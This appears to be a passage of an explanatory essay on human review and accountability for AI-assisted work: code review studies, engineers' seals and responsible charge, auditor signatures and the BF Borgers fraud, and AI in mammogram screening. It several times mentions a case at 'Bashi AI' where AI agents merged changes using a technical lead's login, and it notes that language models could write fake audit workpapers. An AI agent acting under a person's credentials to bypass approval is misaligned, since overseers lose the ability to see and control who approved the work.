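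All such counts can miss approvals like those at Bashi AI, where agents merged changes through the lead's login. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) studied 29,585 pull requests and found that automated accounts carried out only 0.24% of merges. They concluded that merge authority remains almost entirely human. But they identified agents by account type and name, so they would have classed the agents' merges at Bashi AI as human. Their method also errs in the other direction, because a person had reviewed the change first in 33 of the 54 merges by automated accounts. Chung and Hassan acknowledge that the logs show who executed a merge, not who decided on it, and that a 30-second approval looks the same as a thorough review.

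*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about attention by tracking how 400 reviewers' habits changed over time. It is the source of the earlier figures on rising approvals and fewer comments. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust does, because people commented less as they approved more. That inference is weak, since they had no measure of code quality. The evidence makes Monperrus's low opinion of human review plausible for some reviewers but doesn't show that it holds generally.

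Besides producing code for review, coding agents ask permission to take actions such as running a command or reading a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Such an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code the developer later reviews.

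### What reviewers ask of the person behind the change

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. About the same share said they had more pull requests to review since such changes became common. The survey asked how likely they were to accept various changes without further explanation, assuming that the automated checks had passed. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

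| Type of change | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behavior unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap was largest for restructuring, where passing tests are weak evidence that nothing else changed. Most reviewers wanted an explanation for security-sensitive code, regardless of who had written the code.

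The gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The AI question always came second and, unlike the first, asked about additional *human* explanation. The answers are also self-reports. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same survey, cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged code revisions labeled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect on what they accepted.

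Reviewers' stated reasons are more informative. Before starting to review an AI-authored change, 66.5% wanted the tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. In the companion paper, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause on an AI-authored change, twice the share who gave it for a human-authored one. If they still had doubts at the end of the review, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change and 19.4% would block a human-authored one.

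No law requires these reviewers to find an owner for the code. They want someone who can explain it now and repair it later. A more accurate model would make that need less urgent but wouldn't remove it entirely. Rahman and colleagues propose a "stewardship trace", a visible record of what AI generated, what a person revised and tested, and who will maintain the result. At Bashi AI, an agent with the lead's login could have filled in the whole trace, so the trace would need the same protection as the approval.

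## The professional engineer's seal

State law requires a licensed engineer to approve a bridge design, so an engineering firm can't drop that review the way a software company can usually drop its second reviewer, by changing a setting.

In the United States, state boards license engineers. Their joint body, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), writes the exams and a model law that states can adapt. The model law, as set out in NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), requires applicants to pass the exams and to have good character, approved education and experience, and five references. Someone with an accredited degree typically needs four years of experience.

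Licensed engineers put a seal, a personal stamp or its digital equivalent, on their finished drawings and reports. Under Alabama's rule, reproduced in the law firm Baker Donelson's survey of state sealing laws, an engineer who seals a document must also sign it. By doing so, the engineer certifies that they are competent in the subject and responsible for the work.

### Responsible charge

Engineers may generally seal only work over which they had "responsible charge", which the NCEES model law defines as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) explains that the engineer must take part from conception to completion, and must either make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing drawings someone else has prepared, without having been involved in developing the design, is not enough.

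Suppose an AI designs a footbridge, and an engineer then rechecks every calculation and finds no mistakes. The engineer still shouldn't seal the drawings, because checking a finished design doesn't meet NSPE's definition of responsible charge, however accurate the AI is. To meet it, the engineer would have to direct the design as it develops, for example by setting the loads, choosing the materials and rejecting some of the layouts.

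NSPE is a membership society and can't take away anyone's licence, but some states have similar rules that bind engineers. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires the engineer to have and use the authority to change or reject both work in progress and the final product, through continuous examination and direction.

Other states accept a review at the end if the original designer was also licensed. Utah's rule, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets an engineer seal plans by another licensed engineer or an architect after a thorough review and any necessary corrections. Missouri's highest court reached a similar result in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers* (2008). An architect had refused to seal the plans for a warehouse and office until the client paid another $17,000. The client hired Bird, an engineer,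 who reviewed and modified the plans and sealed every page. Nobody claimed the final plans were substandard, but the state board suspended Bird's licence for three years because Bird hadn't supervised the architect. The court reversed the decision, holding that an engineer can "prepare" a document without drafting it from scratch and that the duty to supervise applied to the work of unlicensed subordinates.

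An engineer who rechecked every calculation in an AI's design could try Bird's argument. But an AI has no licence, so a court following this reasoning would probably treat it like an unlicensed drafter. A licence is some evidence of competence, so the distinction isn't arbitrary, but it means that an AI with an excellent record would get less trust than any licensed architect.

Missouri has another rule for an engineer who takes over unfinished work or adapts a standard design. That engineer can take responsible charge by redoing all the professional work, including the calculations and building code research, but need not redo the drafting. If boards applied this rule to AI designs, a firm would save little besides the drafting.

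### Can an engineer reproduce the AI's work?

North Carolina has some of the most demanding guidance on AI. In July 2025, its licensing board approved the *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. An engineer who uses AI must exercise direct control, maintain complete oversight of all data inputs, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. The board also tells engineers to use only data that a licensee has verified, and to keep records of inputs, outputs and checks. The guidelines build on the state's binding rule on responsible charge, which puts the burden of proof on the engineer. Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation for the board, repeats that work must be "reproducible without AI".

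Whether an engineer can meet that last condition depends on what counts as the output. Engineers have long relied on structural analysis software whose results would take too long to work out by hand. It divides a structure into many small pieces and solves thousands of equations together to find how far each part moves and how much force it carries. But the method is published, and a second program given the same inputs should produce nearly the same answer. An engineer can also run simple checks, such as whether the upward forces at the supports add up to the weight above them. The guidelines exclude only AI programs, so an engineer could use this software to reproduce an AI's figures for the forces in a beam.

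Reproducing a whole design is harder. If an AI compares a million possible roof trusses and picks the lightest, an engineer can use ordinary software to confirm that the chosen truss is strong enough, but probably couldn't arrive at the same truss independently. The guidelines call for results that the engineer can understand, replicate and "if necessary" reproduce, which leaves unclear whether confirming the truss's strength is enough. If the board accepts that, engineers can meet the condition for most complex designs by paying for a second analysis, but if they have to arrive at the same design, they can meet it only for simple ones.

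Some uses would not be allowed under either reading. A model might predict from sensor data how fast a crack in a bridge will grow, more accurately than any conventional method. Because no other method gives the same answer, an engineer couldn't base a sealed report on the prediction, however often the model had been right. The board would be accepting less accurate predictions so that engineers can check the ones they use.

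That choice is defensible because most firms don't know how often an AI design tool makes dangerous mistakes, and an independent calculation protects them even if they never find out. So the condition partly reflects how hard it is to measure AI's reliability, as well as the wish to have someone to blame. But the guidelines don't relax it for a tool whose reliability somebody has measured.

Texas took a lighter approach. The state board's *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as another software tool. It says engineers should review AI outputs for completeness and accuracy and not use AI for work they aren't already competent to do, and it concludes that the board's existing rules are adequate. A position statement in NCEES's *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) falls between the two. It calls for independent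 checks before anyone uses an AI's output and for verifiable results, a standard that is easier to meet than reproducibility. It also urges state boards to write their own AI rules.

In autumn 2026, an NSPE group on AI was still collecting views from engineering firms, insurers and lawyers and exploring policy recommendations, according to the notice for its October webinar, *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026).

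### Case 24-2

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on cases involving unnamed engineers. In 1990 it accepted that engineers could seal documents produced with computer-aided design software. Later, in Case 98-3, it considered an engineer who bought a CD-ROM advertised as making any construction project as easy as pointing and clicking, then offered design services without experience in the field. The board found this unethical because technology must not replace engineering judgment.

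Case 24-2, published as *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer whose recently retired mentor used to review the engineer's drafts. A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant, along with plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site the engineer had monitored for over a year. The engineer used AI for both.

The engineer supplied the information for the report, refined the AI's draft with a few prompts, checked key facts against journal articles and searched for copied phrasing. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments for the site. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features required by local regulations.

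The board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. But the engineer had put the client's private information into an open AI system without permission and had left out technical citations. With the plans, the violation was failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing them and giving them to the client. Using AI to draft them wasn't unethical in itself.

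The board found no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though it favored openness when AI does a substantial part of the work.

The board cited NSPE's definition, under which a review at the end isn't enough, but it seems to have decided the case mainly on how carefully the engineer reviewed the documents. The engineer supplied the inputs for both documents and reviewed both after the AI had drafted them, yet one passed on this point and the other failed. One was a report and the other a design, so the comparison has limits, but it suggests the board may be more lenient in practice than the definition implies. The board compared using AI to giving a problem to an engineering intern, and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it. An engineer could work this way with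 a design agent, as long as they don't leave it alone until the drawings are finished.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals described how the engineers had approved the walkways.

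Jack Gillum was president of the structural engineering firm, G.C.E., and sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, an employee, ran the project. In the original design, six steel rods ran down from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway below. Each walkway hung from the rods independently, so the connections on the upper walkway carried only that walkway's weight.

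The steel fabricator, Havens, found this hard to make and proposed using two sets of rods, one to hold up the fourth-floor walkway and another to hang the lower walkway from it. That doubled the load on the upper connections. The two walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds. If they weighed the same and the rods shared the load equally, the change raised the load on each upper connection from about 12,000 pounds to about 24,000, not counting the weight of people on the walkways.

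Nobody calculated whether the connections could carry this load. Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design them, but Havens had taken the drawings to mean that the engineers already had. The connections on the sealed drawings didn't meet the city's building code even before the switch to two rods. When a technician at G.C.E. asked about the switch, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". An architect also asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was.

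G.C.E. had another chance to catch the mistake when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid the firm an additional fee to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel, but reported that the suspended bridges were satisfactory.

The state board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the decision. Gillum had sealed a drawing without reviewing it or checking that anyone else had. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. The court held that custom was no defence, because Missouri law placed responsibility for the project on "a known and identified certificated engineer". Somebody else could do the work, but the engineer who sealed the plans couldn't delegate responsibility for it. By the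 same reasoning, an engineer couldn't escape discipline by showing that an AI had designed the connection.

The court also held that the engineers could have lost their licences even if the walkways had never fallen, because the offence was disregarding their duty. This rule ought to discourage engineers from signing work they haven't checked, but it didn't produce a check at the Hyatt, even when the owner paid for one. A single disaster can't show how often the threat of losing a licence makes engineers check, because errors they catch in time don't lead to inquiries.

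### Sealing other people's work, and forging seals

Engineers use the term "plan stamping" for sealing work without having had responsible charge of it. Discipline figures give only a rough idea of how common it is. According to Evans's presentation, the North Carolina board had 164 cases in fiscal year 2025. About 48 were against individual engineers, or about 1.4 per 1,000 of the state's roughly 34,000 licensed engineers. Evans groups the cases by who was accused, not by offence, so plan stamping could account for at most those 48 and some of the cases against engineering firms.

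The true rate could be much higher, because the board depends mostly on complaints. Members of the public brought 47% of the engineering cases and other engineers brought 21%, while building inspection departments brought only 5%. A client who gets a permit quickly and has no trouble with the building has little reason to ask whether the engineer read the drawings. The threat of discipline doesn't deter everyone, either. The board had already taken action against 28 of the people accused in 2025, a total of 42 times.

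An engineer whose seal is forged may never have heard of the project. NCEES reports a rise in complaints about fraudulent seals on freelance websites such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer, but gives no count. A contractor, often in another country, offers engineering services under a real engineer's name and licence number. The fraud is often discovered when the client receives nothing or when an official calls the engineer with a question. Much of the work that is delivered is substandard. Evans adds that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents.

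An NCEES committee agreed in 2026 that the model rule on seals needed updating because of the rise in forgeries, but it proposed no change because nobody had yet determined what security measures to add. The chair of another committee suggested replacing the image of a seal with the kind of digital authentication that banks use.

That would make forgery much harder. It would do less to prevent plan stamping, because an engineer could let an AI agent use their digital key, much as agents at Bashi AI used the technical lead's login.

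### When a city checks the plans

A city's permit is a separate approval from the engineer's seal. In Bird's case, the planning commission had rejected the first version of the plans and listed the changes it wanted, but an engineer still had to seal the final version. Some cities now use AI to compare plans with the building code. This can do part of the reviewing official's work, but it doesn't replace the engineer's seal, and an official still issues the permit.

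Such a check might have flagged the Hyatt connections, which fell short of the Kansas City code on the original drawings, if the system could calculate the loads. It would also have needed to cover later changes, because the second set of rods appeared in the fabricator's drawings. But engineers who come to expect the city's software to catch their mistakes may check less themselves, much as Duncan left the connections to Havens.

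### Whom does the rule protect?

The profession defends the seal mainly as a way to ensure that someone competent is accountable. In June 2026, Alaska came within days of losing its engineering licensing board after the governor vetoed a bill to extend it. Legislators overrode the veto 45 to 15. Elizabeth Beckett, the president of NCEES, argued in its *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that the central question in the debate was who would design the state's gas projects and be accountable for their safety.

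People outside the profession share some of this view. *ACEC Research* (2026), an article in the trade magazine HPAC, describes a study in which researchers interviewed 21 people, including engineering firms' leaders, project owners, technology vendors and insurance professionals. The interviewees strongly agreed that engineers remain responsible for their work however they use AI. The institute behind the study belongs to an association of engineering companies, but clients and insurers have their own reasons to want a responsible engineer.

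One objection to these rules is that they also protect engineers from competition. In Bird's case, the Supreme Court of Missouri noted that members of the licensed occupations make up most of the state's licensing boards. The architect in the fee dispute filed the complaint against Bird, and a lawyer for the state urged heavy discipline because the case had "ruined" the architect's career. The court objected that licensing exists to protect the public, not licensees' income.

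The profession's positions on AI give similar grounds for suspicion. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) adopted a policy that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgment, without naming a level of performance that would change its position. NSPE wants people who build or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same licensing standards as engineers. It has also urged federal agencies to have AI verified by a third party, with a professional engineer in responsible charge. Both proposals might improve safety, but they would also create work for engineers.

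The case for having an accountable person seems stronger than the case for involving that person from the start. The Hyatt collapse offers some support for early involvement, because the fatal change came partway through the project and a reviewer who saw only the original drawings would have missed it. But Duncan was in charge when the fabricator proposed the change, and he approved it without the necessary calculations. A reviewer who arrived at the end and recalculated every connection on the final drawings would have done more good.

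Utah already accepts that kind of review when the designer has a licence. A state could extend the exception to AI tools that have passed independent tests on designs with known faults, while still requiring an engineer to recheck and seal the work. The engineer would still be responsible for the bridge, but could seal a sound design without having directed it from the beginning.

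## The auditor's signature

A company's managers prepare its annual accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fairly stated. Listed companies need this opinion just as a bridge design needs an engineer's seal. Auditing offers better evidence about signatures than engineering does, because researchers could compare audits before and after changes to the rules on naming the partner in charge. Britain changed its rules in 2009, and the United States did so in 2017.

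### Who reviews an audit before the firm signs

An audit opinion gives reasonable, not absolute, assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to someone relying on them. Auditors rarely check every transaction. They test samples, ask banks and customers to confirm balances, and question managers' estimates. If they find a serious problem that the company won't correct, they can issue a qualified opinion, which states the problem. The SOC 2 report that Bashi AI was preparing for comes from an audit of a company's controls instead of its accounts.

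Junior staff run most of the tests and record them in workpapers, which a manager reviews. The engagement partner leads the team and decides what opinion to give. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies. Its standard on supervision, AS 1201, lets the partner delegate much of the reviewing but not the responsibility for the audit. ISA (UK) 220, the British version of an international standard, requires the partner to be involved enough throughout the audit to judge whether the conclusions are sound.

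A second experienced auditor, the engagement quality reviewer, then examines the team's most important judgments. Under the PCAOB's AS 1220, the firm can't issue its report until this reviewer agrees. British rules require the same kind of review for listed companies. Regulators, the PCAOB in the United States and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) in Britain, also inspect some finished audits.

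A British engagement partner signs the audit report in their own name on behalf of the firm. An American partner signs only the firm's name, and the firm identifies the partner on a separate form.

### What AI does on an audit

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) looked at the automated tools of the six largest UK audit firms. Some use machine learning to check all of a client's revenue transactions or journal entries (the individual records in its books) for unusual ones. When the firms described their tools in 2024, they were using generative AI only for chatbots and similar aids. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) covers more ambitious uses, such as language models that summarise board minutes and agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. ACCA, an international accountancy body, reports in *AI-related risks in audit* that firms' use of such tools has continued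 to accelerate.

The FRC's announcement of its guidance, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), restated that under auditing standards "the human auditor is always accountable". But the FRC says a lighter human review may be appropriate if a tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it. A firm may even accept a tool that makes more mistakes, as long as the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a misstatement. That could happen if the tool examines every transaction, where people would have tested a sample.

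The FRC describes an imaginary firm whose tool summarises a client's board minutes and flags passages that suggest a risk. The tool has to cite the minutes for everything it includes, but the firm still requires the auditor to read them and confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The firm considered a more complex tool that might have made reading the minutes unnecessary, but doubted that current models could produce good enough summaries every time. It also thought that having the auditor read the minutes was a more efficient way to gain confidence in the result.

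So in this example the person reads the minutes because of doubts about the AI. A model with a better record could end the reading without any change in the law, but the signature would remain. In the earlier formula, the FRC lets firms adjust the checking to the error rate but leaves S, the value of having an accountable signer, unchanged.

ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* describes the March guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. If so, American auditors then had only the PCAOB's more general standards to work from. The UK version of ISQM 1, the international quality management standard, is also general. It requires firms to make sure their technology is appropriate and staff use it appropriately. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) adds that auditors must record their use of AI tools in the audit file, where an inspector can find it.

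Firms would need to know how well the tools work before they could safely reduce human checking. All six firms in the FRC's review tested tools before releasing them, for instance by comparing a tool's output with the expected answer. But none formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly tracked how many teams used a tool, typically to manage licences. The firms gave these answers in 2024 and were planning to do more, so some may have started measuring the effect on quality since.

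An audit firm could compare AI-assisted audits with ordinary ones by counting later corrections to the accounts, but the results would come slowly. A faulty software change may crash a website within hours, while a misstatement in a company's accounts can stay hidden for years. In one large American sample, an average of 786 days passed between the start of a misstated period and the company's announcement that it would correct its accounts, and that figure leaves out errors nobody ever found. By the time the firm had its results, it would probably have replaced the AI tools it was testing.

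### Britain requires partners to sign

The British rule applied to financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Before then, the report carried only the firm's name. The partner was already responsible for the audit, so the rule mainly let anyone reading the accounts see who the partner was.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' accounts before and after the requirement took effect. Audit quality can't be observed directly, so they looked for signs of it in the accounts, including abnormal accruals. Accruals are amounts a company records before any cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for yet. Managers can use them to make profits look better, so researchers estimate a normal level with a statistical model and treat large differences from it as a warning sign.

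In the first year of the rule, abnormal accruals fell and companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold. Meeting a threshold, like abnormal accruals, may be a sign that managers adjusted the figures. Auditors also issued more qualified reports and charged higher fees. Carcello and Li compared the British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, and the results generally still pointed to better audits. Abnormal accruals fell by 0.041 relative to a comparison group. Researchers usually measure accruals as a share of a company's assets, so this would be a fall of about 4% of assets, which is large for a rule that only requires a signature.

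Carcello and Li, quoted in the law firm Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, suggest that a more accountable partner may have the team do more work. The higher fees are consistent with this explanation, but also with partners charging more because they face greater personal risk.

The study's timing is a problem because the first signed reports came out in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when many companies' profits and accruals were changing for other reasons. Foreign comparison groups remove this effect only if the crisis affected the foreign companies' accounts in much the same way. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment* (2017) used companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, which had already required signatures for at least two years. It found that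 more analysts began to follow British companies than expected from the comparison group. This suggests that people outside the companies valued the change, but it is weaker evidence about whether partners checked more.

### The United States puts the name on a form

In 2009 the PCAOB also proposed having partners sign in their own names, partly because it thought signing would make them feel more accountable. Audit firms objected that partners already had strong reasons to be careful, and that naming them in the report would expose them to more lawsuits and raise costs. After six years of argument the PCAOB settled on a compromise. The partner still signs the firm's name, but the firm names the partner in a separate document, Form AP, which it files on the PCAOB's website within 35 days of the report first appearing in a company filing. The large firms doubted that this would make partners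 more accountable, but they worried much less about the legal risk.

The rule took effect for audit reports issued from 31 January 2017. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that in the rule's first year audit quality improved, fees rose and audits finished sooner. They compared each company with itself a year earlier, so other changes that year could have affected the results.

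In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes. Li had also co-written the British study. The team began with the same before-and-after comparison, using between 2,203 and 3,226 companies depending on the measure. Like Burke and colleagues, they found that abnormal accruals fell and fees rose. They then compared these changes with those over a similar period at companies that the rule shouldn't have affected.

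For the first comparison, they searched the investor websites of 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies for annual-meeting material. Some companies had introduced their audit partner at the meeting and published a recording or transcript, so those partners' names were already public. If being named makes a partner more careful, the new rule should have had more effect on partners whose names had never been public. The second comparison group was companies whose auditors signed between July 2016 and 30 January 2017, just before the rule applied.

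The apparent improvement largely disappeared. Eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no statistically significant difference from either group. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner, relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4% relative to those of the partners who were already public, but not measurably relative to those of the second group.

A null result can mean only that a study was too small to detect an effect. In the comparison with partners already named, the 95% confidence interval for abnormal accruals ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The British fall of 0.041 is more than twice the largest fall in that range. So the American rule may have had some effect on accruals, but probably a much smaller one than Carcello and Li reported for Britain.

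Each comparison group has weaknesses. A partner may feel less pressure from being named in a meeting transcript than in a searchable database, and companies with different year-ends tend to be in different industries. Cunningham and colleagues got the same null result with British companies as a third group, which partly addresses these weaknesses. But they looked only at the first year, and their measures describe a company's accounts more than its auditor's diligence.

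### Why the two countries differ

One explanation is that signing affects people in a way that being named on a form doesn't. Some American investors argued this when the PCAOB dropped the signature. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Blay and colleagues that found no substantial change in audit quality in the Netherlands, which also made partners sign.

American partners also had more to fear before the rule. The PCAOB could already inspect their work and punish them personally, and shareholders could bring class actions, which Cunningham and colleagues say British law prohibited. Being named in public may add little pressure on a partner who already worries about inspectors and lawsuits. This seems the more likely explanation, but the two countries differed in both the type of disclosure and the legal risk, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The financial crisis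 may also have led the British study to overstate the effect.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?*, a 2024 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, notes that early studies also found no significant stock market reactions to Form AP filings. If investors don't react to the names, partners have less reason to worry about their reputation among investors. In Deng, Kim and Ye's economic model, named partners cut their fees aggressively to advance their careers. Lower fees could leave less money for checking, but the first-year American studies found that fees rose or stayed about the same.

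### BF Borgers

BF Borgers was an audit firm in Lakewood, Colorado, with many public clients, including Donald Trump's media company. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

According to the SEC (2024), Borgers had staff copy the workpapers from a client's previous audit, change the dates and present them as new work. The workpapers described planning meetings that never took place. They also falsely recorded that Borgers, as engagement partner, and a quality reviewer had reviewed and approved the work. The firm then issued reports stating that its audits met PCAOB standards, and more than 500 company filings included that false statement.

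Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* describes how BF Borgers produced the approvals. Its audit software required separate electronic sign-offs from the staff auditor, the partner and the quality reviewer. Borgers gave one employee the usernames, and that person signed as all three within seconds, so the file appeared to show three layers of review.

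No quality reviewer approved the firm's audits and quarterly reviews behind at least 1,625 filings and disclosures between January 2021 and June 2023, including 336 annual and 1,039 quarterly reports to the SEC. In that period, 369 clients made filings that relied on the firm's work, and the SEC found that at least 75% of those filings involved work that fell short of the standards. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and neither may practise as an accountant before the SEC again.

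The American rule on naming partners was in force throughout. BF Borgers had to file a Form AP for each of these audits, and in one inspection the PCAOB found that the firm had filed late in five of ten cases.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

The layers of review inside the firm failed because one person controlled them. The PCAOB counted four people who led audits in 2021, but the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) calls Borgers the sole audit partner. A quality reviewer is supposed to be able to refuse approval, and it's hard to see who at BF Borgers could have refused the owner.

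Inspectors, on the other hand, noticed the problems early. These are the results of the PCAOB's inspections, as the board and Hamilton & Associates Law Group report them:

| Inspection | Audits reviewed | Audits found deficient |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 7 | 7 |
| 2019 | 9 | 8 |
| 2021 | 10 | 10 |
| 2022 | 11 | 11 |

The PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) shows how little checking was possible. The firm had grown from 80 public clients to 168 in two years. One partner was responsible for 147 audits, which leaves about 1.7 days for each in a 250-day working year. Two people acted as quality reviewer on about 96% of the audits, and neither appeared to have the knowledge the role required. They shared one login, which engagement partners could also use, and it recorded every review under the initials "DA". As with the shared GitHub account at Bashi AI, the record didn't show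 who had approved the work.

But an inspection report doesn't close a firm. The PCAOB completed this one in December 2022, almost two years into the period covered by the SEC's charges. Anyone could then read that all ten audits were deficient. American law, however, bars the PCAOB from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality controls unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months of the report. The public therefore couldn't learn about the 147 audits or the shared login until December 2023 at the earliest, months after the period in the SEC's charges had ended.

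Inspectors also depend heavily on what the auditor gives them, because they see the workpapers and the client's public disclosures but have no direct access to the client's books or managers. They can establish that the evidence for an opinion is missing, but often can't say whether the accounts are wrong.

Other authorities imposed penalties that were small or applied to other people. In 2018, Colorado's accountancy board fined Borgers $1,000 and the firm $3,000 over an auditor who had no Colorado licence, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group. The PCAOB suspended one former BF Borgers auditor in 2019 and barred another in 2022. Neither action prevented the firm from taking on clients.

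Clients also kept coming. A public company has to file audited accounts, and a report from a registered firm meets that requirement even if nobody did the work. Some clients may have been deceived. Others may have wanted a quick signature and asked few questions, like a developer who hires an engineer to stamp plans.

Canada's regulator acted faster. CPAB's *Canadian Public Accountability Board and BF Borgers CPA PC* (2024) reports 19 significant findings in two audit files that CPAB inspected in 2023. That November, CPAB banned the firm from taking new Canadian clients and ordered it to use an outside quality reviewer. BF Borgers accepted a new client anyway and completed two audits without an approved reviewer. In April 2024, CPAB ended the firm's registration, so it could no longer sign opinions for Canadian public companies.

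### When a signature changes behaviour

None of this evidence shows that a signature improves audits by itself. Even in Britain, where the effect looked largest, regulators were already inspecting audits when the signature rule was introduced, so partners were signing work that might later be examined. In the United States, naming partners who already faced inspections and lawsuits made little measurable difference. At BF Borgers, the naming rule and repeated bad inspection results didn't change the owner's behaviour, and the audits stopped only when regulators took away the right to sign.

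Most plausibly, a signature makes people more careful when they expect someone to check the work and act on what they find. BF Borgers is an extreme case, since most partners don't invent their workpapers, but weak audits are common even without fraud. The PCAOB found deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, up for the second year in a row. It selects many audits because they are riskier, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

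AI could make inspection harder. BF Borgers left evidence because it reused old workpapers with new dates, whereas a language model could write plausible, distinct workpapers for each client. The FRC's requirement to document AI tools on the audit file wouldn't expose a firm that was willing to falsify the file. An inspector would need evidence from outside the file, such as a bank's confirmation of a balance or system logs showing how long the partner had the documents open.

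## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

Unlike an auditor's mistake, which can stay hidden for years, a breast cancer that a radiologist misses often grows until it causes symptoms, and screening programmes record when that happens. Researchers can therefore measure how well people and AI read mammograms (breast X-rays), and a Swedish trial did so with about 106,000 women. The AI did well, but at least one radiologist still read every scan.

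### One reader or two

Screening looks for cancer in women who have no symptoms. A reader either clears the mammogram or recalls the woman for more tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes two workflows in its introduction. In single reading, mainly an American practice, one radiologist decides. In double reading, common in Europe, two people read each mammogram separately, and a panel settles disagreements.

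According to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, specially trained radiographers can read mammograms in England's screening programme, so not every reader has to be a doctor.

Double reading finds more cancers, but it doubles the work, and nearly all mammograms are normal. Double reading also gives European programmes an easy way to start using AI, because they can replace one of the two readers and still have a person who answers for the result. An American clinic has only one reader, so AI can't take over a whole reading there without removing the person who signs the report.

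### The MASAI trial

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to standard double reading or reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

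In the AI group, software gave each exam a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Replacing two readers with one on every exam would halve the work. MASAI cut it by 44%, which implies that about 12% of exams still went to two radiologists. The results were:

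| Measure | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection and workload figures come from earlier analyses summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the readers cleared.

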